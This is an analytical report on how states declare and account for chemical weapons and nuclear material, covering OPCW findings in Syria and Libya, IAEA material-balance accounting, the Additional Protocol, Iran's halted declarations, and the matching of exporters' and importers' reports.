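Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, travelled to Damascus for talks that the organisation called "long, productive and very open" (quoted in al-bab, *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, 2025). His staff began visiting suspected sites in March 2025.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May 2026, states that the organisation had so far visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At least four of the locations appeared to be places that Syria should have declared.

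Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information suggesting that over 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Some of those suspicions will probably prove wrong, so the declaration probably left out fewer sites than that. The rate of four in twenty-odd visits cannot be extrapolated to the rest, because security and the teams' own priorities determined where they went first. The OPCW (2026) has begun a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, which amounts to redoing the declaration from scratch.

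The biggest find came in May 2026, when a team found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations in central and northern Syria, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *سورية* (2026), an article on the news site Arab 48, reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW gave the exact numbers as 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The article also reports ingredients for the nerve agent sarin and 18 arrests.

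The mission said that Syrian searches had identified the sites and that Syrian specialists had found the weapons, which inspectors then checked. The OPCW says its own team found them with Syrian support. Both accounts could be partly right, but in either case the discovery depended on a government willing to give inspectors access.

According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the new authorities amended the declaration on 15 June. They added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites where they were keeping what they had found. In August, OPCW inspectors confirmed that the inventory matched the amendment and watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs. They had not verified the destruction of any chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. The other 12 of the 54 bombs that the mission had counted may still have been in storage.

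Ibrahim (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, that in early November of that year an OPCW team had identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

At the end of June, 19 of the 26 issues with Syria's declaration were still unresolved, the same number as when Assad fell. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) was therefore premature in describing the May discovery as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounting. The OPCW may just need time to analyse the new evidence, but a cooperative government had not yet been enough to complete the record.

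### Concealment or poor records?

The May report lists the finds and repeats that the 2013 declaration cannot be considered accurate and complete. Arias was blunter the next day, saying that the former government had "withheld information and unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" the OPCW, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, writes that the report confirmed the declaration as "a deliberate fraud", which goes further than the report itself does.

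Three pieces of evidence support him.

The rockets are probably the most damaging evidence. The United Nations record *10164th Meeting (AM)* describes them as the same type used in the August 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria filed its declaration two months later. If its army carried out the attack, its officers are very unlikely to have forgotten the rockets by then.

According to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Syria used sarin against civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The declared chemicals had left the country three years earlier, so officials had either kept some back in 2013 or made more later. If they made more, the original declaration could have been accurate on sarin when Syria filed it, but Syria would still have broken the convention. This reasoning holds only if Syria was responsible for the attack, which Assad's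 government denied. By early 2023, OPCW investigators had blamed Syrian forces for all five of the attacks they had examined. Three of those took place in Ltamenah, a town in the same region, less than two weeks before Khan Shaykhun.

Syria's new authorities have also handed over documents that were supposed not to exist. They gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of papers in January 2026 and three more in March, and those three alone held more than 7,500 pages. By November the total had passed 100,000 pages, according to a Syrian minister quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The programme evidently kept records on a large scale, though some of these papers may have come from places where Assad's officials never looked, and they may not answer the questions the OPCW was asking.

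Disorder probably accounts for part of the rest. Under the new government, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo already reported to the OPCW. Syria disclosed the loss in its monthly report and opened an army investigation, which had reached only preliminary findings by May 2026. If a government that wants to find everything can lose 75 cylinders, some of the old government's discrepancies may also have been genuine losses. Disorder could reasonably explain a missing quantity of some ingredient, but not the omission of four research sites.

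### Libya's undeclared shells

Libya's omission was smaller than Syria's and in one way more surprising, because Muammar Gaddafi's government had offered to disarm. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and it joined the convention early the next year. Libya declared about 24 tonnes of mustard gas, over 1,000 tonnes of ingredients, more than 3,000 unfilled aerial bombs and its production plants. It soon crushed the bombs under OPCW supervision, and had destroyed about half of the mustard gas when the 2011 uprising stopped the work.

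Libya's declaration listed no filled munitions. Late in 2011, after Gaddafi's fall, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more mustard gas. When inspectors visited in January 2012, the Libyans also asked them to examine some artillery shells, which turned out to be chemical weapons. The undeclared stock consisted of more than 500 shells and a few bombs filled with mustard gas, plus some mustard gas that had not been loaded into weapons. By early 2014, Libyan teams had destroyed the stock in a sealed detonation chamber under OPCW verification, with foreign help, mostly American.

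Inspectors had visited declared sites for seven years without finding this stock. Loading mustard gas into shells is hazardous, specialised work, so someone in the old government must once have known about the shells, and concealment seems the more likely explanation. But the new authorities needed inspectors to tell them what the shells were. An official who compiled the 2004 declaration from an incomplete inventory could also have failed to recognise them.

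### When an amendment is a good sign

In all these cases, the weapons themselves came to light in a different way from the earlier clues.

| What was missing | What exposed it | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| Syria: eight chemical warfare agents | Inspectors' samples | The former government had declared five by October 2022 |
| Syria: nerve agent work at a plant declared as unused | Samples and other evidence gathered by inspectors | The former government had declared no types or quantities by October 2022 |
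| Syria: bombs, rockets and another production plant | The new government's searches and OPCW visits | The new government amended the declaration in June 2026 |
| Libya: shells and bombs filled with mustard gas | The new government's report, then inspectors' identification | The new government declared and destroyed them |

Foreign intelligence may have helped, particularly in Syria. The OPCW says only that its list of over 100 suspected locations comes from "information available" to it, which could include tips from member states.

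Counting amendments would not distinguish these cases. The former Syrian government's amendments added a production facility, chemicals and munitions, and so did the June 2026 amendment. An honest state can also amend often because it keeps finding old chemical weapons, made before 1946. By the end of 2024, 19 states had declared 157,445 of these, and states are still finding more. If a Belgian farmer ploughs up a gas shell from 1917, Belgium's total rises, but this doesn't suggest that the government hid the shell.

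A better test is whether the state reported the item before anyone confronted it with evidence. Libya's new authorities did, while Assad's government mostly did not, although the public record doesn't give the history of each amendment. It also matters whether an amendment discloses more than the inspectors' evidence already shows. Syria admitted to five agents when laboratory analysis of samples had pointed to eight. A state correcting an honest mistake also has little reason to withhold the papers and witnesses that would let inspectors confirm the correction.

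The new governments passed these tests, but honesty was easy for them because each was exposing its predecessor's crimes. Syria's also stood to regain its suspended voting rights, which the other members restored in July 2026. The cylinders missing near Aleppo are a harder test of its candour, because they disappeared while it was in charge.

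## How prompt and consistent are nuclear material accounting reports?

Outsiders cannot tell how many nuclear accounting reports arrive late. The OPCW lists the date of each state's chemical declaration, but the IAEA does not appear to publish anything comparable. The evidence on consistency is better, because inspectors can check a report's figures against each other and against their own measurements of the material. The amount a plant held at its last stocktaking, plus what came in and minus what went out, should equal the amount there now.

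### From the plant to Vienna

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. Under the model text for these agreements, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", each with its own account. A reactor can be a single area, while a fuel factory may have three.

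Plant operators do most of the accounting. They weigh and analyse the material, sort it into batches, and keep the ledgers and shipping papers for at least five years. The national authority checks their data, converts it into the IAEA's format and sends it to the agency. In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission, which deals with the IAEA. Guidelines to the EU rules, reproduced by Lexaris, exempt holders of finished goods such as uranium-glazed ceramics, but require every other holder of nuclear material to report.

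| Report | What it contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under the agreement, as of the last day of the month in which it takes effect | 30 days after that day |
| Inventory change report | Each receipt, shipment, loss or other change, batch by batch | 30 days after the end of the month |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at a stocktaking | Attached to the material balance report |
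| Material balance report | The account for the whole period between two stocktakings | 30 days after the stocktaking |
| Special report | A possible loss of material, or a change that could have let someone remove it | Without delay |

In a guide for national authorities, IAEA (2016) puts the limit for special reports at 72 hours.

A state can report a change in its nuclear material on time and still be two months behind, because it has 30 days from the end of the month in which the change happened. If a fuel plant ships a batch on 1 March, the state has until 30 April to report it. The 30 days can also start at the end of the month in which the operator established the change, which may be long after it happened. For instance, plutonium builds up in reactor fuel while the reactor runs, but the operator reports it only when the fuel comes out or at a set time afterwards.

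Every six months the IAEA sends the state a statement of what each area should contain according to the reports so far, so that national officials can spot any disagreement. For a disused plant, the state must still send at least an empty listing and an empty balance every year until the material has gone and the IAEA has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned. These serve the same purpose as nil returns in the arms registers.

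### When does a missing 0.8 kg matter?

The balance for each area follows one equation:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its books should then show 105 kg. At the next stocktaking, the staff measure 104.2 kg.

100 + 40 − 35 − 104.2 = 0.8 kg

A plant can also turn out to hold more plutonium than its books show, which makes the difference negative. Nobody can measure exactly how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank or stuck inside a pipe, so a plant that processes powders and liquids almost never gets a difference of zero. At a site with only sealed, countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA generally expects a difference of exactly zero.

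Whether 0.8 kg matters depends on how well the plant measures. Take a typical error of 0.5% on each of the four quantities, with the errors independent of one another. The typical errors are then 0.5, 0.2, 0.175 and 0.521 kg, and they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.175² + 0.521²) ≈ 0.77 kg

The 0.8 kg discrepancy is about as large as the measurement error in the balance, so it is weak evidence that any material is missing. The same discrepancy would be stronger evidence if the instruments were more precise. The last column below assumes that errors are normally distributed.

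| Typical error of each measurement | Typical error of the balance | Chance of a gap of 0.8 kg or more, in either direction, from measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.77 kg | About 30% |
| 0.25% | 0.38 kg | About 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.15 kg | About 1 in 5 million |

A thief who knew the plant's measurement error could therefore take a little each period and keep the loss within that error. Adding up the balances over many periods can expose this. If the plant with 0.5% errors has the same receipts, shipments and 0.8 kg gap for ten periods in a row, the total gap is 8 kg, which is the IAEA's planning figure for one plutonium bomb. Each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory and cancels out of the sum, so the typical error of the total is only about 1.2 kg. The 8 kg gap is more than six times that error and needs an explanation.

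The explanation may still be innocent, because a badly calibrated scale is wrong in the same direction every time. The IAEA describes two such cases without naming the countries. In one, at a fuel factory, the cumulative gap grew with every balance until the IAEA and the state worked out how much each measuring point contributed and corrected the bias.

The other plant processed highly enriched uranium, which is usable in bombs, and its cumulative gap grew for several years. The operator looked for faulty measurements and unrecorded flows, the national authority audited the accounts, and the IAEA analysed process data and visited the plant. One of the main causes was uranium in the plant's waste, which nobody had measured or recorded.

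In both cases the reports could have arrived on time and in the right format and still been wrong. The problem showed up in the arithmetic, but only after the gap had built up over several balances. The guide does not give the number of plants that have had similar problems, so the two cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

### What is public about late and faulty reports

The IAEA's detailed yearly assessment, the Safeguards Implementation Report, is restricted. It goes to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The public gets a summary, the Safeguards Statement, with some background. The Board can lift the restriction on individual papers, as it did on 20 November 2025 for a report on Iran (IAEA (2025)), but it does not routinely do so for the full Safeguards Implementation Report.

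There appears to be no public count of late, wrongly formatted or inconsistent accounting reports, either by state or in total. Published rules are of little help in estimating how often these problems occur. The US rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), cover what operators must report, with separate sections on initial inventories, inventory changes and special reports, much as the model agreement does.

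The IAEA's reporting instructions show some likely sources of error. The reporting format has two older versions, both still in use when the instructions appeared. One dates from the punched cards of the early 1970s and allows eight characters for a batch name, while the other allows 16. If a shipper uses a longer name and the receiver's system can hold only eight characters, the receiver has to rename the batch. Some countries also use accounting codes with no close equivalent among the IAEA's, so officials can make mistakes when converting them. The IAEA recommends that plants and national authorities use its terms from the start.

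Paper reports are another source of error, because retyping them can introduce mistakes that have nothing to do with the state's honesty. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly IAEA report to its member states, describes new software that reduces manual data entry when declared information arrives in hard copy. So at least some states still send paper, although the IAEA recommended electronic reporting in 2016.

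The IAEA does not publish the number of corrections to accounting reports, and that number would be a poor measure of their quality anyway, as is the number of amendments to a chemical weapons declaration. States may base a material balance on the data available at the time and correct it later, and a single report can consist entirely of corrections to several earlier ones. An IAEA format specification includes a field for identifying the entry that a correction replaces.

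The IAEA has the information to judge states' performance. It routinely evaluates the material balances of every plant that processes nuclear material in bulk and has more than one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. It also has a questionnaire that helps it assess national authorities and decide where they need assistance. It does not publish a ranking of states, presumably because the data are confidential and publishing one might make states less cooperative.

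The public figures mostly describe the IAEA's own work. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. No arms register is checked nearly as much, and the checking probably encourages states to keep careful accounts, but outsiders cannot calculate an accuracy rate from these figures.

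Good accounts are also of limited use where inspectors cannot go. According to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech to the IAEA Board about the implementation report for 2025, the agency could not verify some material that Ukraine had declared earlier, because of wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control. The agency still reached a conclusion about Ukraine's declared material, but could not conclude that the country had nothing undeclared. It also could not verify material at several Iranian sites because Iran did not cooperate.

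### States excused from reporting

Many states have almost no nuclear material, perhaps a few sources in hospitals and universities. In 1974 the IAEA standardised a short agreement for them, the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the ordinary safeguards rules. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and stayed below limits taken from the model agreement, including one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. By mid-2025, 99 states had such a protocol in operation, more than half of all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

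The original text suspended a state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency therefore had to take the state's word that it qualified, and could not tell a state with nine tonnes of uranium from a state with none. In 2005 the Board called the original text a weakness in the system and approved a revised one. The revised text restores both provisions and also requires a state to tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility.

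The Board could not impose the new text because each state had to agree to change its own protocol. Nearly twenty years later, 15 states still had the original text. For 2024, the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, but none for these 15. It explained in its report to members that it had no initial report from these states and no right to verify anything in them, and that they had had ample time to change their protocols.

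The IAEA's finding about the 15 states mainly reflects a change in the agency's own practice, as it stopped treating an absence of information as reassurance. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, appears to show that the IAEA still gave such states an ordinary conclusion for 2023. Comparing the two years could therefore give the false impression that the 15 states had got worse. The finding does not accuse them of anything, and nothing suggests that they had started hiding material.

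Four states (Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia) amended their protocols in 2025, which left 11 states with the original text and no conclusion. The IAEA drew conclusions for 179 of 190 states that year, according to a summary of the agency's 2025 statement by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The count of 190 excludes three NPT members that had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2025. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought theirs into force in 2026.

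The remaining gap probably involves little nuclear material. The protocol is risky mainly because a state can change its plans while keeping the same protocol. Saudi Arabia kept the original text until 2024, although it had been building its first research reactor for years. The revised text would have ended its exemption once it decided to build.

### Two initial inventories under test

An initial report is harder to check than later ones, because there is no earlier balance to compare it with. The model agreement lets inspectors visit to verify the report, but it only requires the state to list what it has on a single date, not to explain how it came to have that amount. In the early 1990s, the IAEA tested the initial reports of two states that had run secret programmes, North Korea and South Africa.

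North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and its initial report arrived on 4 May, almost four weeks early. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory to collect traces.

The amount of americium in a plutonium sample shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was separated. Separation removes the americium, which then slowly builds up again as one of the plutonium isotopes decays. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had declared, so there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

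As with Syria's chemical samples, laboratory analysis showed that the declaration was wrong, but the IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the earlier separations. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they could have used to determine how the reactor had run in earlier years.

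South Africa's agreement took effect in September 1991, and its initial report arrived on 30 October, the last permitted day. The report listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium, as required, but did not mention that much of it had recently been inside six nuclear bombs. The government had built the bombs in secret and dismantled them before the agreement took effect.

Measuring the stock was fairly easy, but inspectors also had to find out whether South Africa had made more than it declared. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much uranium had gone in, how much had come out enriched, and how much had remained in the depleted uranium. At first the amounts did not balance, partly because earlier measurements of the depleted uranium had been poor. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

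President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993. South Africa then gave inspectors access to former weapons sites and to people who had worked on the programme. It had already destroyed many of the technical papers on the bombs, but the enrichment records survived. That September the IAEA concluded that, within the limits of measurement, the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

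South Africa and North Korea both reported on time, so punctuality would not have distinguished them. Both governments also withheld part of the truth at first. South Africa hid its weapons programme for a year and a half after joining the NPT. The two states differed in how they responded when the figures did not add up. South Africa supplied production records and allowed further visits, which narrowed the gap. North Korea closed the sites that probably held the explanation, and the IAEA has never been able to verify its initial inventory.

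## What have states declared under the IAEA Additional Protocol?

The Additional Protocol requires states to tell the IAEA about their nuclear sites, research, factories and exports, which accounting reports on nuclear material don't cover. These declarations are confidential, and the IAEA does not appear to publish how many are late or incomplete. The protocol's public rules require states to report exports of nuclear equipment, but not to count the equipment they hold.

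### Why Iraq's hidden programme led to a new protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s, while it was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb. Inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, and those accounts could balance while undeclared work went on elsewhere. Some of that work took place at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, close to buildings that inspectors visited regularly.

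Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. According to the IAEA, this discovery and later events in North Korea showed that inspectors also had to look for material and activities that a state had not declared. The agency could take some new measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. Its staff worked on the problem for four years, according to the US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, and the Board of Governors approved a model protocol in May 1997.

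Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. The IAEA reported that in June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not yet brought an additional protocol into force.

### What states declare, and when

The table lists the main requirements of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). The "fuel cycle" means the steps from processing uranium to handling used reactor fuel.

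| Subject | What the state declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | A map and a description of every building | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Research | Fuel cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Manufacture | The place and scale of 15 listed activities, such as assembling centrifuges | Within 180 days, then yearly |
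| Mines | The location, status and capacity of uranium mines | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Plans | Fuel cycle plans for the next ten years | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Equipment exports | The identity, quantity, destination and date of each export | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Equipment imports | Confirmation of an export that another state has notified | Within 60 days of a request by the IAEA |

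The 180 days start when the protocol takes effect for the state. Yearly updates are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year. For private research on sensitive subjects such as enrichment, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to obtain the information.

The rule on buildings addresses the problem at Tuwaitha. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) include sample declarations for an imaginary country, Ruritania. The sample for a nuclear power station lists the water treatment plant and a 70-square-metre cafeteria as well as the reactor.

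A state with nothing to report under one heading enters "Nothing to Declare", and if nothing has changed since the previous year it enters "No Change". If an update omits an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes that the entry is still valid, so a factory would stay listed if an official forgot to report its closure.

The yearly cycle also makes some information old by the time it arrives. If a workshop starts making centrifuges on 2 January 2025, the state does not have to declare this until 15 May 2026, more than 16 months later. For a centrifuge exported on the same day, the notice is due by 30 May 2025.

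### Which equipment the IAEA hears about

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-rotating cylinder called a rotor tube. A state whose factories make rotor tubes must declare each factory's address and the scale of its work. In one sample declaration, a company in the fictional state of Ruritania can make about 200 rotor tubes and assembled centrifuges a year and made 20 during the period covered. The guidelines also accept approximate figures, such as the factory's capacity and the share in use.

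Export notices are more exact, giving the name and address of the company that will use the item. The guidelines suggest including serial numbers where appropriate, but only the protocol is binding, and it requires the item's "identity" without mentioning a serial number.

The next table follows a rotor tube through the system.

| Event | What the protocol requires |
|---|---|
| A factory could make rotor tubes but makes none | Nothing |
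| The factory makes some | A yearly entry on the scale of production |
| It sells some to another company in the same country | Nothing |
| It exports some | A notice for that quarter |
| A company in another country receives them | Confirmation, if the IAEA asks that country |
| The buyer stores, moves or scraps them | No separate notice |

A state's description of a nuclear site might mention stored equipment, but it does not have to give a count. The ordinary safeguards agreement partly makes up for this by requiring states to give the IAEA the layout of important equipment in their nuclear plants, but it doesn't cover spare machines in a warehouse or parts in a workshop that has no nuclear material.

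The two equipment lists also differ. A state must notify the IAEA when it exports a reactor pressure vessel or a main coolant pump, but making them is not among the 15 activities it has to declare. The export list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so a general-purpose machine tool would not be on it even if a centrifuge workshop bought one. The Board can amend both lists, and changes take effect four months after it adopts them.

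### Why the notices do not add up to an inventory

An analyst who wanted a running count of centrifuges would need something like the balance for nuclear material:

Stock now = stock at the start + made + imported − exported − scrapped

The protocol provides good figures for exports and rough ones for production. Imports appear in the supplier state's export notices if that state has a protocol in force or reports voluntarily. No article requires states to declare how many items they held at the start or how many they have scrapped.

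Suppose a factory can make 200 centrifuges a year and reports using about half of that capacity for five years. That suggests it made about 500 centrifuges. If its country imported 50 and exported 100 over the same period, the country's stock should have grown by about 450. But if "about half" could mean 40% to 60%, the increase could be between 350 and 550, before subtracting any centrifuges the country scrapped. These figures also don't show how many centrifuges the country had at the start, which could be none or 5,000.

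The IAEA does not claim to keep such a count. In IAEA (2014), a paper on India's protocol, the secretariat reminded the Board that it would not systematically verify information provided under the protocol, and that its checks were not tied to "quantitative yardsticks such as inventories of nuclear materials".

Rough figures may still be enough for the IAEA, which uses them to check whether a state's equipment fits its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA would have reason to question a country that makes rotor tubes, exports none and has no declared enrichment plant, whether it made 80 tubes or 120. A treaty that capped the number of machines would need the exact figure.

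### Questions, then access

IAEA analysts compare each declaration with the state's other declarations and accounting reports, and with inspection results, satellite images and trade information. If they find an inconsistency, the IAEA can ask the state to clarify or expand its declaration. The agency cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer.

The IAEA can also request "complementary access", a visit beyond ordinary inspections of nuclear material. It normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the IAEA usually needs to give only two hours' notice.

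The IAEA has weaker rights at equipment factories than at nuclear sites, where it may visit selected places just to make sure that nothing is undeclared. It can visit an equipment factory only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Inspectors may examine the factory's production and shipping records, which could help them check the declared numbers. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

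An importing state's confirmation helps match records, and under the protocol it also allows the IAEA to ask to visit the place where the imported equipment is in use. An exporter's notice alone does not give the IAEA this right, though the IAEA may still ask to take environmental samples at any location it chooses.

There is little public evidence on how well states declare. In its 2025 report to members, the IAEA says it processed declarations and sent feedback as required, but it doesn't say how many declarations were late or how often it had to ask questions. The 2004 guidelines urge states to send updates early to avoid "a sudden flood of data on 15 May", which suggests many states file close to the deadline. They also say that nearly all states that had declared by then had followed the recommended format, but this doesn't show whether the declarations were complete.

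The IAEA revised those guidelines after collecting suggestions and problems from states and its own staff, article by article. Judging by the clarifications, at least some officials found the requirements hard to interpret, such as whether to declare a factory that had stopped production before the end of the period (yes, in the first declaration) or parts made for the state in another country (no).

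### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state it can evaluate, usually that the nuclear material the state declared remained in peaceful activities. The "broader conclusion" is that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which means the IAEA has also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force can receive the broader conclusion.

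In a June 2026 statement, the EEAS said that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. For 2024, the IAEA reported the same number with the broader conclusion, including Morocco for the first time, and 61 under evaluation. The EEAS figures add up to 138, the number of eligible states that the IAEA counted in June 2025, so just over half of the eligible states had the broader conclusion.

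The timetable explains part of the delay. If a protocol takes effect on 1 September 2024, the state's first declaration is due by 28 February 2025. A state that follows the IAEA's advice describes its situation as of 31 December 2024 in that declaration. The first yearly update covers 2025 and is due by 15 May 2026. The IAEA could therefore wait more than 20 months after the protocol takes effect before it has two of these declarations to compare.

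The rest of the delay is probably because it is hard to show that something does not exist. One unexplained trace in a sample or one unexpected shipment could lead to questions, a visit, laboratory work and more questions. The IAEA has more to check in a state with a large nuclear industry, and a small national authority may take longer to answer. The IAEA also has to repeat the evaluation every year, so a state can lose the conclusion after receiving it.

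Some of the 63 states joined recently, such as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose protocol took effect in 2025. For Ukraine, the obstacle is the war. It would therefore be unfair to treat the 63 states as poor reporters. The number is a useful measure of how much work the IAEA still has to do, but not of how many declarations are wrong.

### How Iran's declarations stopped

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. It stopped in February 2021 under a law its parliament had passed two months earlier to demand sanctions relief.

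Iran has sent no updated declarations since then, and inspectors have had no complementary access, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026). A state applying the protocol would have owed six yearly updates in that time. The IAEA considers the halt contrary to UN Security Council resolutions, even though Iran has not ratified the protocol.

Unlike the protocol, the 2015 deal gave the IAEA a way to track Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. It also covered rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. In June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it went, and IAEA (2025) says this record cannot be restored. Even if Iran let inspectors count its centrifuges, they could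 not be sure that it had shown them every machine made since then.

The loss was greater for equipment than for nuclear material, because Iran continued to account for its material until June 2025. The IAEA could still estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities. That included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, not far below the level normally used in bombs. The IAEA could not give a figure for Iran's current stock of centrifuges.

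### Iran's reasons, and the position in late 2026

The attacks of June 2025, which the United States joined, interrupted ordinary safeguards as well. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA Board adopted a resolution on its nuclear programme. American and Israeli forces attacked again from 28 February 2026.

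In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security. It repeated the argument in November, saying that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran also restated its "firm commitment to resume full implementation of its safeguards obligations" when conditions allow. State broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

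A deputy foreign minister set firmer conditions for the damaged sites. He said in an interview reported by Asharq Al-Awsat that inspectors could return there only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's demands had been met.

The security argument has some force, because a declaration locating surviving centrifuges would help anyone planning another strike, and Iran would have to trust the IAEA to keep it secret. However, this does not explain why Iran stopped sending protocol declarations in 2021, four years before the June 2025 attacks. It is also less convincing for facilities that the attacks did not affect. A year after the attacks, the IAEA was receiving no information about ten of these facilities and had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

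Inspectors may learn little from a declaration if they cannot visit the site. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but attacks on Iran began before inspectors could visit. A year later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. In November 2026, the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, which it had still not inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

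The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that inspectors visited Bushehr that month but no other facility. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA called for gradual steps towards inspectors' return and said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is not the same as finding that Iran had diverted any.

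## Do exporters' and importers' reports agree?

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask a buyer to confirm a seller's export notice. Under the arms registers and the chemical convention, both sides are supposed to report the same transfer. UNODA's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) calls this a "built-in verification mechanism" but acknowledges that not all the reports match. The two sides' reports to the UN Register have agreed in at most about 40% of cases. About 70% of the larger chemical transfers show a discrepancy. Most of the differences that researchers have explained came from record-keeping, not deception.

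### How two-sided matching works

Two-sided matching has four steps:

1. Pair each export entry with the import entry that seems to describe the same transfer.
2. Compare the item, quantity, date and partner country.
3. Classify the result as agreed, different in some detail, or reported by one side only.
4. Ask both governments about anything that does not agree.

Suppose country A sells weapons to country B, and an analyst has both countries' reports.

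| Transfer | A's report | B's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tanks | Exported in 2024 | Imported in 2024 | Agreed |
| Four helicopters | Exported in 2024 | No entry | Reported by one side |
| Two warships | Exported in 2024 | Imported in 2025 | Dated in different years |

In the 2024 reports alone, A and B agree on one transfer in three, and both the helicopters and the warships seem to be missing from B's records. The warships appear in B's 2025 report, because A counted them when it handed them over at its shipyard in December and B counted them when they reached port in January.

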